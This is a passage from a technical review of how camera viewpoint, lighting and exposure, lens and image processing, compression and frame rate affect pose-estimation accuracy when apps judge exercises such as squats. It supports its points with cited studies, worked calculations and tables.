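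In another experiment, the researchers built each model from correct repetitions at the best angle, then used it to assess repetitions filmed from up to 35 degrees away. Most features remained reliable when the camera was within 5 to 10 degrees of the original position, but several deteriorated quickly beyond 15 degrees. This test is closer to home use, where a patient who set up the phone with a physiotherapist has to put it back in roughly the same place. The results also suggest that keeping the camera position consistent can matter more than the choice of angle. When the researchers built a new model at each position, MediaPipe's squat scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.55 from 10 degrees to a full right profile.

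### Why the studies favour different views

To measure a knee angle, other researchers usually recommend filming from the side. *Accuracy Evaluation of 3D Pose Reconstruction Algorithms Through Stereo Camera Information Fusion* found much larger errors in MediaPipe's three-dimensional knee angles from a frontal camera than from a side camera. In *Validity of multiple human pose estimation tools for measuring knee impact angles*, which used videos of older adults falling, OpenPose's average knee error was 14% from the side and 71% from the front. WHAM, another pose estimation tool, had similar errors from both views, 13% from the side and 15% from the front.

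*UCO Physical Rehabilitation* suggests the opposite. It compared several pose estimators on rehabilitation exercises filmed by five cameras. Errors in two-dimensional joint angles were smallest with the more frontal cameras and largest with those at the sides. The study averaged its results over different exercises, so they may not apply to a squat.

Differences between the tasks explain much of this conflict. An app that accepts a squat at 90 degrees needs something close to the true knee angle, which favours a side-on camera. An app that counts squats only has to distinguish "up" from "down". Moving a level camera around the person doesn't change how far the hips drop in the picture, so a frontal view can be good enough for counting even though it distorts the knee angle badly.

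The best view for spotting an error depends on the direction of the movement. From the front, knees that cave inward move across the picture, while knees that go past the toes move towards the camera. Jánošová and colleagues found that shrugged shoulders stood out best from the front, and knees past the toes from 45 degrees or more. A half-profile view at 30 degrees shows some of the movement in both directions. *Classifying simulated gait impairments using privacy-preserving explainable artificial intelligence* found a similar pattern in walking. Its classifiers did better overall on side views, but recognised two types of gait slightly better from the front, probably because the distinguishing movements were easier to see there.

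A system that compares patients with their own earlier repetitions can also tolerate distortion, as long as the distortion stays the same. At half-profile, even small changes in camera position matter a great deal. Take a 90-degree knee with the thigh and shank sloping equally, filmed from 30 degrees off the front. By the projection formula, turning the camera 10 degrees changes the measured knee angle by 12 to 15 degrees, depending on the direction, far more than the same turn does near a side-on view. Half-profile is therefore a reasonable choice for a personalised model if the camera is carefully returned to the same position each time, but a poor one for an app with a fixed angle threshold.

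For squats, MediaPipe's separability differed little between the two views. It was 0.51 and 0.53 from the two full profiles, compared with 0.55 at 30 degrees. But Oliosi and colleagues' system counted squats badly from the side, and that result needs explaining. The task can't be the reason, because a side view shows both the hips dropping and the knees bending.

The software may have learned from too few side views. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *MEBOW*, labelled the direction that about 130,000 people were facing in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs that is among MoveNet's training data. Every direction occurs, but people facing the camera are especially common. This could make MoveNet less reliable from the side. However, the same system counted push-ups far better from the side than from the front, so a general weakness with side views is not enough to explain the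 result. The network that labels frames as "up" or "down" may have its own gaps in its training, but it is proprietary, and the paper doesn't report which viewpoints its training videos covered.

The phones' position on the floor could also have caused errors, since low cameras are rare in training photographs. But *Comparison of marker-less 2D image-based methods for infant pose estimation* also attributes the larger errors from its diagonal camera to hidden joints, since a baby's raised arms and legs can point along the line of sight. Hidden joints would also help explain why human labellers did worse on images from that camera.

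In the squat study, a low camera might have reduced accuracy everywhere, but it can't by itself explain the differences between views, because all 12 positions were on the floor. The closest phones may well have cut off part of the body. To capture both the feet and the head of someone 1.74 metres tall, the participants' average height, a phone on the floor has to cover about 63 degrees vertically at 90 centimetres, but only 41 at 2 metres.

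Dai, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Partial Skeleton Visibility for Action Recognition* that systems expecting a complete skeleton perform far worse when some joints are outside the frame. Their network, which gives almost no weight to joints marked as invisible, outperformed strong existing methods by up to 68.8% in the most restricted views. But cropping doesn't explain the squat results either. A standing person is equally tall from every direction, yet at 90 centimetres the system was right 86.4% of the time from the front and never from the side.

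Joints hidden by the body itself fit the pattern better. In the stereo camera study, MediaPipe's typical knee error from the side camera was 10.7 degrees for the near leg and 25.1 degrees for the partly hidden far leg. A system that measures only the near knee avoids the larger error, but one that feeds all 17 keypoints into a neural network may not. During a push-up, the frontal camera has the worst view because the head and shoulders hide much of the body. A diagonal camera reduces both problems, and it gave the best result for both exercises.

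Hidden joints don't explain all the errors, however. A side-on push-up also hides an arm and a leg, yet the system counted those sets correctly about 70% of the time. The squat counts from the side at 180 and 200 centimetres were wrong by exactly one repetition, but a system that couldn't find the legs should have lost more than one in some sets. A more likely cause is that the frame labels or the counting rule missed the first or last squat, although the paper doesn't report which one went uncounted. Filming the same squats from the floor and from hip height, then running a second counter on the same videos, would help separate these explanations.

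Until someone does that, the advice to film squats diagonally applies only to this counter. A developer using a different one can't assume it fails at the same camera angles.

### Recognising activities from unfamiliar views

Researchers who study activity recognition test viewpoint more directly by training a model on some cameras and testing it on another. Activity recognition means naming what someone is doing, such as drinking or jumping, rather than judging how well they do it. The best-known test of this kind is the cross-view test of NTU RGB+D 60, a collection of 56,880 clips of 40 people performing 60 actions. Models train on clips from cameras at 0 and 45 degrees, then label clips from a camera at −45 degrees.

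Scores on this test are now close to perfect. *Heatmap Pooling Network for Action Recognition from RGB Videos* (2025) reports 99.7% accuracy for HP-Net, which combines the video with features taken from around estimated joint positions. The test set contains 18,932 clips, according to *Resource-Efficient RGB-Only Action Recognition for Edge Deployment* (2026), so HP-Net mislabels about 57 of them.

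This test is easier than it sounds because the three cameras filmed the same performances. The training footage from two of them shows the same people, the same room and often the same movement as the test footage from the third. That third camera also stands only as far to one side as a training camera stands to the other. By contrast, a phone on a gym floor differs from the training cameras in height and distance as well as direction.

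The same networks do much worse on Toyota-Smarthome, a set of everyday activities filmed in an apartment:

| Network | NTU RGB+D 60, new camera | Smarthome, new people | Smarthome, new camera (two tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP-Net | 99.7% | 81.6% | 57.9% and 67.4% |
| PoseConv3D | 99.6% | 53.8% | 21.5% and 33.4% |

These columns differ in more than viewpoint. The Smarthome scores give every activity equal weight, however many clips it has, while the NTU score is the share of all clips labelled correctly. *Resource-Efficient RGB-Only Action Recognition for Edge Deployment* cautions against comparing scores from different tests even within one dataset, since each test divides the people and cameras differently. Still, the table shows that two networks 0.1 percentage points apart on NTU can be more than 30 points apart on Smarthome.

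A high average in a single test can also hide poor accuracy on some actions. Dao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Motion Pattern*, trained a skeleton-based model three times, leaving out a different NTU camera each time. Accuracy on the omitted camera was 94.4%, 93.1% and 93.4%. Among the individual actions they report for the first camera, however, accuracy ranged from 65.7% for writing to 98.4% for jumping up. The model recognised typing and punching only 81.7% of the time. An action that depends on small hand movements can be unreliable from a new viewpoint.

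Average accuracy also doesn't measure how often a model's verdicts on the same performance differ between two cameras. If the model is right 94% of the time from each camera, its mistakes could fall on the same performances or on entirely different ones, so the share of performances it gets right from one camera and wrong from the other could be anything from 0 to 12%.

Better keypoints would help with some of these errors. In *Skarimva*, Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif (2026) argue that progress on NTU had stalled because of poor skeletons rather than poor classifiers. Replacing the original single-camera skeletons with ones calculated from several cameras cut the error rate by more than half. Their test used new people instead of a new viewpoint, so it doesn't show how much this would help when the camera moves.

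How a system stores the skeleton also matters. In *Biomechanically consistent real-time action recognition for human-robot interaction*, Li, Chalabi and colleagues (2025) trained the same type of network on either 3D joint positions or 3D joint angles, then moved and rotated the test skeletons to imitate a change of camera. Accuracy was 49% with positions and 87% with angles, because rotating a whole body changes the position of every joint but not joint angles such as the bend of the knee. The test favoured angles because the researchers calculated the skeletons from two calibrated cameras and changed the viewpoint afterwards, so the simulated move didn't hide any joints or add any depth errors.

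The clearest test of a large change in viewpoint comes from drones. In *UAV-OVO*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted videos of 155 actions by how steeply the camera looked down. They trained models on views of up to 30 degrees, discarded those between 30 and 40, and tested on both familiar views and views steeper than 40 degrees. Each test set had 3,100 videos, with the same number of each action, so a different mix of actions couldn't cause any difference in results between them.

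| Model | Familiar views | Steeper views |
|---|---|---|
| X3D-M | 68.5% | 25.5% |
| MViTv2-B | 66.5% | 33.9% |
| LATER | 67.1% | 35.6% |

X3D-M was slightly better than MViTv2-B on familiar views but clearly worse on steep ones, so a developer who tested only from the usual angle would have chosen the wrong model. The researchers' own method, LATER, adjusts for the average shift in the network's internal features when the viewpoint changes, but it recovered less than 2 points of MViTv2-B's 32-point loss.

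Viewpoint may not account for all of that loss. To match the mix of actions, Xia and colleagues added 981 steep videos, nearly all from a different drone and with different backgrounds. But LATER's accuracy also fell on the discarded views between 30 and 40 degrees, though by less than on the steepest ones, as you would expect from a real viewpoint effect. Moving a phone across a living room changes the view far less than switching to a steep drone angle, so these figures are a poor guide to how many squats an app would misjudge.

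## Lighting and exposure

Two phones side by side film a squat from almost the same direction, but they can still record different images because each camera sets its own exposure, meaning how much light it collects and how strongly it amplifies the signal. A pose estimator can use only what that exposure captured.

### What light changes in the picture

Light arrives as separate photons, so the number a pixel collects varies at random, typically by √N around an average of N. This noise is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100, so in a dim room it can hide the edge between a dark sleeve and a dark wall. Cameras also add thermal noise and rounding errors, which is why Chen, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *UDAPose*, consider simple random speckle a poor imitation of a low-light picture.

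Too much light destroys detail. A pixel in an ordinary picture has a maximum value, usually 255. If a white shirt and the sunlit window behind it both exceed that maximum, they come out equally white and the edge between them disappears, which is called clipping. Black leggings in deep shadow lose detail too, because every pixel there is close to zero. Brightening the picture afterwards amplifies the noise along with the signal and can't restore an edge that the camera never recorded.

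The direction and colour of the light also affect the verdict. A strong overhead lamp casts shadows that add edges to the image. A warm bulb adds a colour cast that can make skin and a beige wall look more alike, and phones correct for it in different ways. Light from behind the person can reduce the body to a dark silhouette, making an arm held in front of the chest hard to see.

Some lamps also flicker, brightening and dimming 100 times a second on a 50-hertz electricity supply. An exposure of 1/100 second covers one full cycle and averages out the flicker, while an exposure of 1/500 second catches only a fifth of a cycle. At 30 frames per second, successive short exposures fall at three different points in the cycle, so the brightness changes from frame to frame even if nobody moves.

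### How auto exposure turns dim light into blur

A camera can brighten a picture in three ways, and *DiffPhysCam* (2025) lists the side effect of each. A longer exposure time adds motion blur, a higher sensitivity setting (ISO) adds noise, and a wider aperture (lens opening) keeps less of the scene in focus. Auto exposure chooses the combination. Most phones have a fixed aperture, so in dim light they can only lengthen the exposure or raise the ISO.

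As *The Way to Modern Shutter Speed Measurement Methods* explains, blur grows with both the speed of the object and the exposure time. For movement across the picture, the length of the streak is

blur = speed × exposure time

Take a wrist moving at 2 metres per second, filmed by a camera whose 1,080 pixels cover 2 metres:

| Exposure time | Blur on the body | Blur in the picture | Light collected, compared with 1/30 s |
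|---|---|---|---|
| 1/30 s | 6.7 cm | 36 pixels | 100% |
| 1/60 s | 3.3 cm | 18 pixels | 50% |
| 1/125 s | 1.6 cm | 9 pixels | 24% |
| 1/250 s | 8 mm | 4 pixels | 12% |
| 1/500 s | 4 mm | 2 pixels | 6% |

When motion blurs a wrist into a streak, the wrist has no single correct position in the image. If the pose estimator marks one end of the 6.7-centimetre streak instead of the middle, its estimate of the direction of a 25-centimetre forearm is off by about 8 degrees. At 1/500 second, the same mistake produces an error of half a degree, but the shorter exposure collects only 6% of the light, so photon noise is about four times as large relative to the signal.

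People sway slightly even when standing still. *A Shape-Aware Total Body Photography System for In-focus Surface Coverage Optimization* (2025) calculates that this sway blurs its skin photographs by 0.44 pixels at an exposure of 1/500 second, compared with 3.66 pixels in another system that used 1/30 second.

Motion blur matters least when the body changes direction. Suppose someone squats smoothly, with their hips dropping 50 centimetres and rising again in two seconds. Halfway down, the hips move at 0.79 metres per second and blur over 14 pixels in a 1/30-second exposure. In an exposure of the same length centred on the lowest point, they move less than half a millimetre, a fraction of a pixel. The blur caused by dim light is therefore unlikely to ruin a check of squat depth by itself, though noise still can.

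Kardolus and colleagues found that their phone-based joint angles were least accurate for the drop jump, in which a person steps off a box and lands. They attribute the error partly to blur and partly to the phone's frame rate of 60 frames per second, which gives few samples while the joints are bending fastest. They suggest a higher frame rate and a shorter exposure, but didn't test how much either would help.

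Two cameras in the same room might use different exposure settings, such as 1/30 second at ISO 200 and 1/120 second at ISO 800. Their pictures would look equally bright, but the moving wrist would blur over 36 pixels in the first and 9 in the second, and the second would have about twice as much photon noise.

Two cameras may not make the same person equally bright. Suppose a window 20 times as bright as the rest of the scene fills half of one camera's picture. The average brightness is then about 10 times that of the room, so a camera that adjusts its exposure to reach a fixed average will make the person about a tenth as bright as a camera facing a plain wall would. Many cameras reduce this error by giving extra weight to faces or to the centre of the picture, but their methods differ.

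### Pose estimation in poor light

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluation Protocols and Validation for Cameras in Indoor Healthcare Monitoring* (Dadashzadeh, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Four cameras simultaneously filmed a healthy man sitting, standing up, walking and turning, while a marker-based system recorded his true joint positions. He repeated the routine in normal indoor light (450 to 600 lux) and low light (50 to 100 lux), with and without furniture in the way.

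The researchers ran two pose estimators on the videos and scored them by average precision (AP), a standard score out of 100 that rises as the predicted skeletons get closer to the true ones. In low light, RTMO lost about 2.5 to 4.5 points, depending on the camera. YOLO26 lost only 1 to 2 points on three of the cameras but 5.4 on the fourth, a Logitech webcam. Furniture blocking the view lowered AP by 3 to 7.7 points, so for these slow movements it reduced accuracy at least as much as a roughly sevenfold drop in light.

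Because the losses were uneven, two cameras that perform alike in daylight may agree less in the evening. But the study had one participant, who did the routine once in each condition, so some of the smaller differences could come from changes in how he moved. The scores also don't show how far the knee angle shifted.

*Development of a Robust, Simple, and Affordable Human Gait Analysis System* reports joint angles measured from smartphone video of people walking. The mean knee error was 5.8 degrees at 50 lux and 4.3 degrees at 9,800 lux. The hip and ankle errors were also higher in the dim light, by 1.0 and 0.3 degrees. The researchers compared each walk with a set of normal gait measurements instead of a simultaneous recording of the same person, so these errors include real differences in how people walk. An extra 1.5 degrees of knee error would matter mainly for squats close to the threshold.

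Pose estimation can fail completely in much darker pictures. The standard test is ExLPose, a dataset from 2023 that includes pictures taken through a filter that removes 99% of the light. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Low-Light Human Pose Estimation through Illumination-Texture Modulation*, identify low visibility and high-ISO noise as the main difficulties in such pictures. Chen and colleagues tested how much training helps, using ExLPose's three levels of difficulty and its separate set of real night photographs from two cameras. The table gives AP:

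| Training | Good light | Filtered: normal | Filtered: hard | Filtered: extreme | Night, camera A7M3 | Night, camera RICOH3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit pictures only | 60.1 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 11.3 | 13.4 |
| Their low-light method | 67.3 | 38.7 | 28.0 | 11.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| The same method with about six times as many source pictures | 71.7 | 47.9 | 37.2 | 19.4 | 70.5 | 69.7 |

The method generates artificial dark versions of well-lit pictures in which people have already labelled the joints, adding noise copied from real dark photographs. It worked much better than first brightening the dark pictures with software, which scored at most 19.3 on the easiest filtered level. More training pictures also narrowed the gap between the two night cameras from 7.1 points to 0.8. A dim living room is far brighter than these scenes, so a home user should not expect the near-zero scores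 in the first row.

Chen and colleagues also examined how the network combines evidence from the picture with learned knowledge of how bodies are usually arranged. It relied on the picture about equally whether a knee was clearly visible or barely visible in the dark. Their design lets the network rely more on learned knowledge when the picture is poor, which improves the average score. But a knee placed by learned knowledge will tend to be where knees usually are, which could hide the unusual position that a system judging form is supposed to detect.

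### Shadows, clothing and skin tone

In homes, the effect of light level is hard to separate from the effects of other things in the picture. Sotoodeh, Ossmy and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pose estimation in newborn infants*, ran six pose estimators on 2,640 frames from parents' videos of eight babies. They report that every model did better in daylight without shadows than in lamplight with shadows, but their averages don't all support this. On a similarity score from 0 to 1, RTMPose fell from 0.79 in daylight to 0.75 in lamplight, while PCT rose from 0.71 to 0.74. The researchers also saw models mistake the baby's shadow for a limb or a second person.

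Clothing made a larger difference. RTMPose averaged 0.80 when the babies wore a vest, which left their arms and legs bare, and 0.62 when they wore an ordinary onesie. The onesie covered the feet and may have been loose, and the babies wearing it lay on a grey background, so the figures don't separate the effect of the clothes from that of poor contrast. The conditions also came from different videos, and most pose estimators are trained on adults, whose proportions differ from babies'.

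*TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) measured differences between skin-tone groups in a related task, recognising facial expressions. F1 scores differed by up to 0.08 between groups, and only about 2% of the pictures showed people with dark skin. The groups are also hard to define, because lighting changes how light or dark a person's skin looks in a photograph. A posture system needs its own test, since the F1 gap for knees and elbows could be larger or smaller than the gap for facial expressions.

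Activity recognition in the dark also remains difficult. *Seeing in the Dark* (2025) calls the problem underexplored and traces work on it from an early dataset, ARID. A later dataset, Dark-48, has 8,815 clips of 48 activities. *OwlSight* (2025) reports 48.2% accuracy on it for its own method and 26.0% for TSN, an older video network. Some of those activities might be hard to recognise in any light, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from darkness.

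### Real photographs under controlled exposure

Many researchers test the effect of light by altering existing images. *PoseBench* (2024) tests pose estimators on images with simulated motion blur, noise, darkness and reduced contrast. *Light-Adaptive Human Body Key Point Detection Algorithm Based on Multi-Source Information Fusion* simulated brightness changes on three frames of rehabilitation exercise and found that MediaPipe misplaced wrists, knees and ankles. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they start from an image that the camera has already exposed well.

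In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) varied the exposure directly. They showed 2,000 pictures of objects on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the room lights on and off, using auto exposure and either 27 or 64 manual combinations of ISO, exposure time and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. The task was to name the object from 200 categories and did not involve people, joints or movement.

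Training ResNet-50, a standard network, with strong digital distortions raised its accuracy on digitally damaged pictures from 51.7% to 57.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the real photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%. Adding real photographs to its basic training, instead of strong digital distortions, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8%. Similarly, a pose estimator that passes a simulated darkness test could still fail in a dark room.

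ResNet-50 recognised 32.2% of the objects with auto exposure and 80.1% with the best manual setting. A small network at its best setting outperformed a network that used auto exposure and had about 120 times as many parameters. The photographs that worked best for the models were sometimes so bright that people had trouble making out the object, so the researchers suggested that cameras should set exposure for the model instead of the human eye.

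However, a screen produces its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it would a solid object. In *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) built the follow-up dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, by photographing 1,000 printed pictures under six lighting arrangements, for a total of 192,000 photographs.

### Lens and the challenge to it

The same paper introduces Lens, a method that chooses the exposure separately for each scene and model. It photographs the scene at several settings, runs the classifier on every photograph and keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident:

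chosen setting = the setting p with the largest value of maxₖ P(k | photograph at p)

Here P(k | photograph at p) is the probability the classifier assigns to category k. Lens needs no retraining or correct labels. It raised average accuracy across 12 model configurations from 59.8% with auto exposure to 85.6% on ImageNet-ES, and from 34.2% to 59.8% on ImageNet-ES Diverse.

Lens takes 2.41 seconds to capture all 27 photographs, which is longer than many squats last. A faster version uses only the settings that are quickest to capture and takes 0.16 seconds. With one small network, it did as well as the full version on the bright screen, but accuracy on printed pictures fell from 39.6% to 31.4%. Even in 0.16 seconds, a wrist moving at 2 metres per second travels 32 centimetres, so the photographs would show different postures.

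Confidence can also be misleading. Suppose a classifier accepts a squat with 60% confidence in two exposures, but rejects it with 90% confidence in a third, where the thigh merges with a shadow. Lens would keep the third. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that overconfident models are a weakness of the method.

In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this by choosing exposures whose internal features resemble those of ordinary training pictures, discarding uncertain predictions and taking a vote among the rest. This gained up to 3.4 percentage points over combinations of Lens with other methods. Digitally changing the colour and brightness of auto-exposure photographs lowered accuracy on ImageNet-ES for all seven methods they tested. The researchers recommend their approach for static scenes.

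That work shares a senior author and both datasets with Lens. A serious challenge came from another group. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures and photographed them in four set-ups, varying the size of the print and the camera's zoom. They tested the same 12 model configurations:

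| Set-up | Auto exposure | Lens | Best single setting, with hindsight | Best setting for each case, with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 28.4% | 49.0% | 51.5% | 74.6% |
| Small print | 53.9% | 52.3% | 55.2% | 79.2% |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 81.3% |
| Large print | 86.3% | 85.1% | 86.7% | 94.7% |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 87.3% | 95.8% |

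Lens beat auto exposure by more than 20 points on the original photographs but lost that advantage in all four new set-ups, where it scored 0.6 to 1.6 points lower. With only 20 pictures, that gap is too small to establish that Lens is worse, and Lens still helped some of the individual models.

Most of the change came from auto exposure. Between the original photographs and the small print, the closest re-creation, auto exposure gained 25 points and Lens gained only 3. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the original auto-exposure photographs were often dark around the object. The camera may have set its exposure for the large white page instead of the small picture on it. Differences in printing, lighting or cameras could also explain the change, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

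The researchers also photographed four real objects (a model dog, two cars and a frog) under three kinds of light. The classifier was right 62.5% of the time with auto exposure, 51.4% with Lens and 97.9% with the best setting for each case. The last figure exaggerates the room for improvement, because it counts a case as a success if any of 288 exposures gives a right answer. Picking one of the classifier's 1,000 labels at random for each exposure would score about 88% by that standard, since any of 118 dog labels, 12 car labels or 3 frog labels counted as correct.

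Luck explains much less of the result for the printed pictures, because a random guess among 200 categories would be right at least once in 27 tries only 13% of the time. A better way of choosing exposures could still improve the results for these pictures a lot. The same measure would be useless for an accept-or-reject verdict, because a coin toss would almost certainly be right at least once in 27 tries.

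### Setting exposure for a moving person

In the four new set-ups, the best single setting, chosen with hindsight, was at most 1.3 points better than auto exposure. This gives a developer reason to distrust any general claim that auto exposure is bad for vision models. But these are photographs of objects, so they don't show which exposure is best for judging a squat.

A fixed exposure can also make a classifier more sensitive to changes in lighting. On ImageNet-ES, switching the room lights on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with auto exposure, but by up to 18.2 points with a manual setting. Locking the camera settings makes sense in a clinic with constant lighting, but much less in a living room where daylight varies.

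A reasonable compromise is to limit the exposure time and let the camera adjust the ISO. For a body part moving at speed v, filmed at r pixels per metre, the longest exposure that keeps the blur within b pixels is

longest exposure = b / (v × r)

A blur limit of 5 pixels allows an exposure of about 1/216 second for the wrist moving at 2 metres per second at 540 pixels per metre. This exposure needs about seven times as much light as 1/30 second to give the same brightness at the same ISO, roughly the difference between the dim and normal rooms in the study by Dadashzadeh and colleagues. Adding a lamp is better than raising the ISO, which would brighten the picture without collecting more photons. The limit can be much looser for a slow squat judged only at its lowest point.

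The direction of the light matters as well as the amount. A window behind the phone lights the person, but one behind the person may cause the camera to underexpose them. If the phone allows it, the app can set the exposure from the area around the body instead of the whole picture.

Giving two cameras the same exposure limit removes one possible cause of different verdicts. Under lamps that flicker 100 times a second, 1/100 second may be a better limit than 1/216. At 1/100 second, the wrist blurs over 11 pixels instead of 5, but the brightness stays steady from frame to frame.

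## Camera hardware, image processing and software

Two phones in almost the same place with the same exposure settings can produce different pictures of a squat, because their lenses, sensors and image processing differ. A live app analyses the resulting picture directly. An app that works on recordings receives the picture after one program has compressed it and another has decoded it, and devices differ in these steps too.

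### Lens and sensor

The lens determines the field of view, the angle that fits into the picture. The main camera on many phones has a focal length equivalent to 24 millimetres, which covers about 72 degrees along the longer side. A wider lens in the same position makes the body look smaller but leaves its joint angles unchanged. But it also lets the user put the phone closer, which strengthens perspective.

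Wide lenses often suffer from barrel distortion, which moves points towards the centre of the picture. A simple model is

r′ = r(1 − kr²)

Here r is a point's correct distance from the centre of the picture, measured in half-heights of the picture, and r′ is its distorted distance. An uncorrected action camera might have a strong distortion of k = 0.05. If it films a 90-degree knee at the centre of the picture, with the thigh and shank sloping equally and each about a fifth of the picture's height long, the angle still measures 90 degrees. If the person squats half a picture height further to the side, distortion shrinks horizontal distances more than vertical ones, and the angle measures about 94 or 99 degrees, depending on which way they face. Phones usually correct most of this in software, but a cheap webcam may not.

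A smaller sensor collects less light. With the same field of view, aperture and exposure time, a sensor of half the area collects half the photons, so photon noise is about 1.4 times as large relative to the signal.

Most phone sensors also read the picture line by line, a design called a rolling shutter. If reading a whole frame takes 20 milliseconds, and the hip and foot are half the picture apart, the phone records them 10 milliseconds apart. In that time, the hips move less than a centimetre during an ordinary squat, but a foot kicking at 15 metres per second moves 15 centimetres. *SloMoDeblur* (2025), a collection of videos from a single iPhone 15 Pro, lists sensor readout among the things that may differ on Samsung, Pixel and Xiaomi phones.

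### From sensor readings to a picture

The image signal processor (ISP) is the camera's hardware and software that turn raw sensor readings into a finished picture. Each pixel on an ordinary colour sensor measures only red, green or blue, so the ISP has to estimate the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. This step, demosaicing, can shift or blur fine edges. Afifi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing*, set out a conventional order for the stages that follow:

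| Stage | What it does | Possible effect on pose estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction | Smooths random speckle | Removes a faint edge between dark leggings and a dark floor |
| White balance and colour correction | Adjusts the sensor's colours to a common standard | Makes skin stand out more or less from a wall |
| Tone mapping | Redistributes brightness | Reveals or hides detail in shadows |
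| Detail enhancement | Sharpens edges | Adds bright outlines around limbs |

In their design, noise reduction and colour correction depend on the camera, while the later stages mostly determine the picture's style. Two phones with the same sensor can therefore produce different pictures if their makers prefer different styles.

Tone mapping shows how much a style can matter. Afifi and colleagues use the curve

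f(x) = xᵃ / (xᵃ + (c(1 − x))ᵇ)

where x is brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Setting a, b and c to 1 leaves the brightness unchanged. Suppose a leg has a brightness of 0.04 and the floor behind it 0.06. After the usual conversion for display (raising each value to the power 1/2.2), the two differ by 12 of the picture's 255 brightness levels. Lowering c to 0.4 brightens the shadows and widens the difference to 16 levels. Setting a and b to 2 instead, for a high-contrast look, narrows it to 7. The sensor recorded the same leg each time, but the edge that a pose estimator has to find is more than twice as strong in one picture as in another.

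Processing designed for one sensor can also work less well on another. *UniISP* (2026) describes a learned image signal processor (ISP) that prepares raw pictures for object detection. On low-light pictures from a Nikon camera, a detector for people, bicycles and cars scored 38.4 (mean average precision, out of 100) when the ISP was trained on pictures from that camera, and 32.1 when it was trained on pictures from a Sony. These scores measure how well software draws boxes around objects, which is a much coarser task than locating a knee.

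Phones process video more lightly than still photographs. Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving Better Moments*, studied Live Photos, in which a phone records a short video around each still. The still combines several raw frames with different exposures, while each video frame comes from a single raw frame, which the phone shrinks early to save time. On an iPhone 16 Pro, the still has 12.2 million pixels and the video frame 2.8 million. The gap may be smaller in ordinary video recording, which doesn't have to share the phone's resources with a still. Even so, testing a posture system on a phone's still photographs can't show how it will perform on the same phone's video.

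### Stabilisation and compression

Electronic stabilisation shifts each frame to cancel camera shake, which requires spare picture around the edges. If this crops the picture's width and height by a fifth, a 72-degree field of view shrinks to 60. In the study of 12 camera positions, a phone on the floor 90 centimetres from a person of average height needed about 63 degrees to fit the whole body in the picture. Cropping could therefore cut off the head or feet on one phone while another with the same lens captured the whole body. A phone may still crop the picture when it is on a stand and has no shake to cancel.

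Compression discards detail to save space, so it matters most when an app uploads recordings to a server. The clearest evidence for exercise comes from *Fast and Robust Video-Based Exercise Classification via Body Pose Tracking* (2022). Its system, BodyMTS, runs OpenPose on videos of the military press, an overhead barbell lift, and labels each repetition as normal or as a particular fault. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

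| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Stronger compression, in training and testing | 81% |
| Stronger compression, in testing only | 78% |
| Half the width and height | 82% |
| One-third of the width and height | 75% |
| Every third frame only | 85% |
| OpenPose version 1.4 instead of 1.7 | 81% |

The stronger compression shrank the test collection from 213 to 34 megabytes. It reduced accuracy more when the classifier had been trained only on higher-quality videos, which is more likely to be the case when a user's phone or connection is worse than the developer's. Results varied by 2 or 3 points depending on which people were in the test set, so the loss from skipping frames may be due to chance. The last row shows an effect unrelated to the camera, since two identical phones could give different verdicts because only one has updated its app.

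Heavy compression also removed the advantage of using a skeleton. On the original videos, BodyMTS scored 87%, and the best network that worked directly from the images scored 83%. When both were trained and tested on the heavily compressed videos, each scored 81%.

Very heavy compression makes a pose estimator miss joints entirely. In *On the Impact of Lossy Image and Video Compression* (2020), a pose estimator's average precision fell by 41.9% at a JPEG quality of 15. Retraining on compressed pictures recovered most of the lost precision. Few apps compress pictures that heavily.

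### How frame rate can hide the bottom of a squat

Suppose someone squats quickly and their knee angle stays below the required value for 0.1 seconds. A phone recording at 30 frames per second captures about three frames in that time. At 15 frames per second it captures one or two, depending on when the frames fall.

An app that only looks for the smallest angle needs just one frame of the bottom position, provided the phone doesn't drop it. If a busy phone drops 10% of frames at random, it loses every frame of the bottom position 0.1% of the time at 30 frames per second, which captures three frames (0.1³), and 5.5% of the time at 15, which captures one or two (the average of 0.1 and 0.1²). Real phones tend to drop several frames in a row, so the risk at 30 frames per second is probably higher than 0.1%.

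Smoothing increases the number of frames needed. In Google's repetition counter, with the smoothing factor α at 0.2 as before, a "down" position that lasts n frames raises the smoothed probability to at most 1 − 0.8ⁿ:

| Frames per second | Frames in 0.1 s | Highest smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 or 2 | 0.20 or 0.36 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.49 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.74 |

With an entry threshold of 0.6, only the phone running at 60 frames per second counts the squat. The developer could make the smoothing depend on elapsed time instead of the number of frames. If it were set to match the smoothing that α gives at 30 frames per second, all three phones would give the same verdict, but they would all reject a squat that was deep enough.

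A program also needs the time at which each frame was taken. Some webcams and pose estimators produce an uneven frame rate, so *Nonlinear Methods for Analyzing Pose in Behavioral Research* (2026) recommends recording timestamps. *The MultiSOCIAL Toolbox*, a program that extracts MediaPipe keypoints from videos, leaves out any frame in which it finds no pose. Treating its output as an evenly spaced recording would make a repetition seem shorter than it was.

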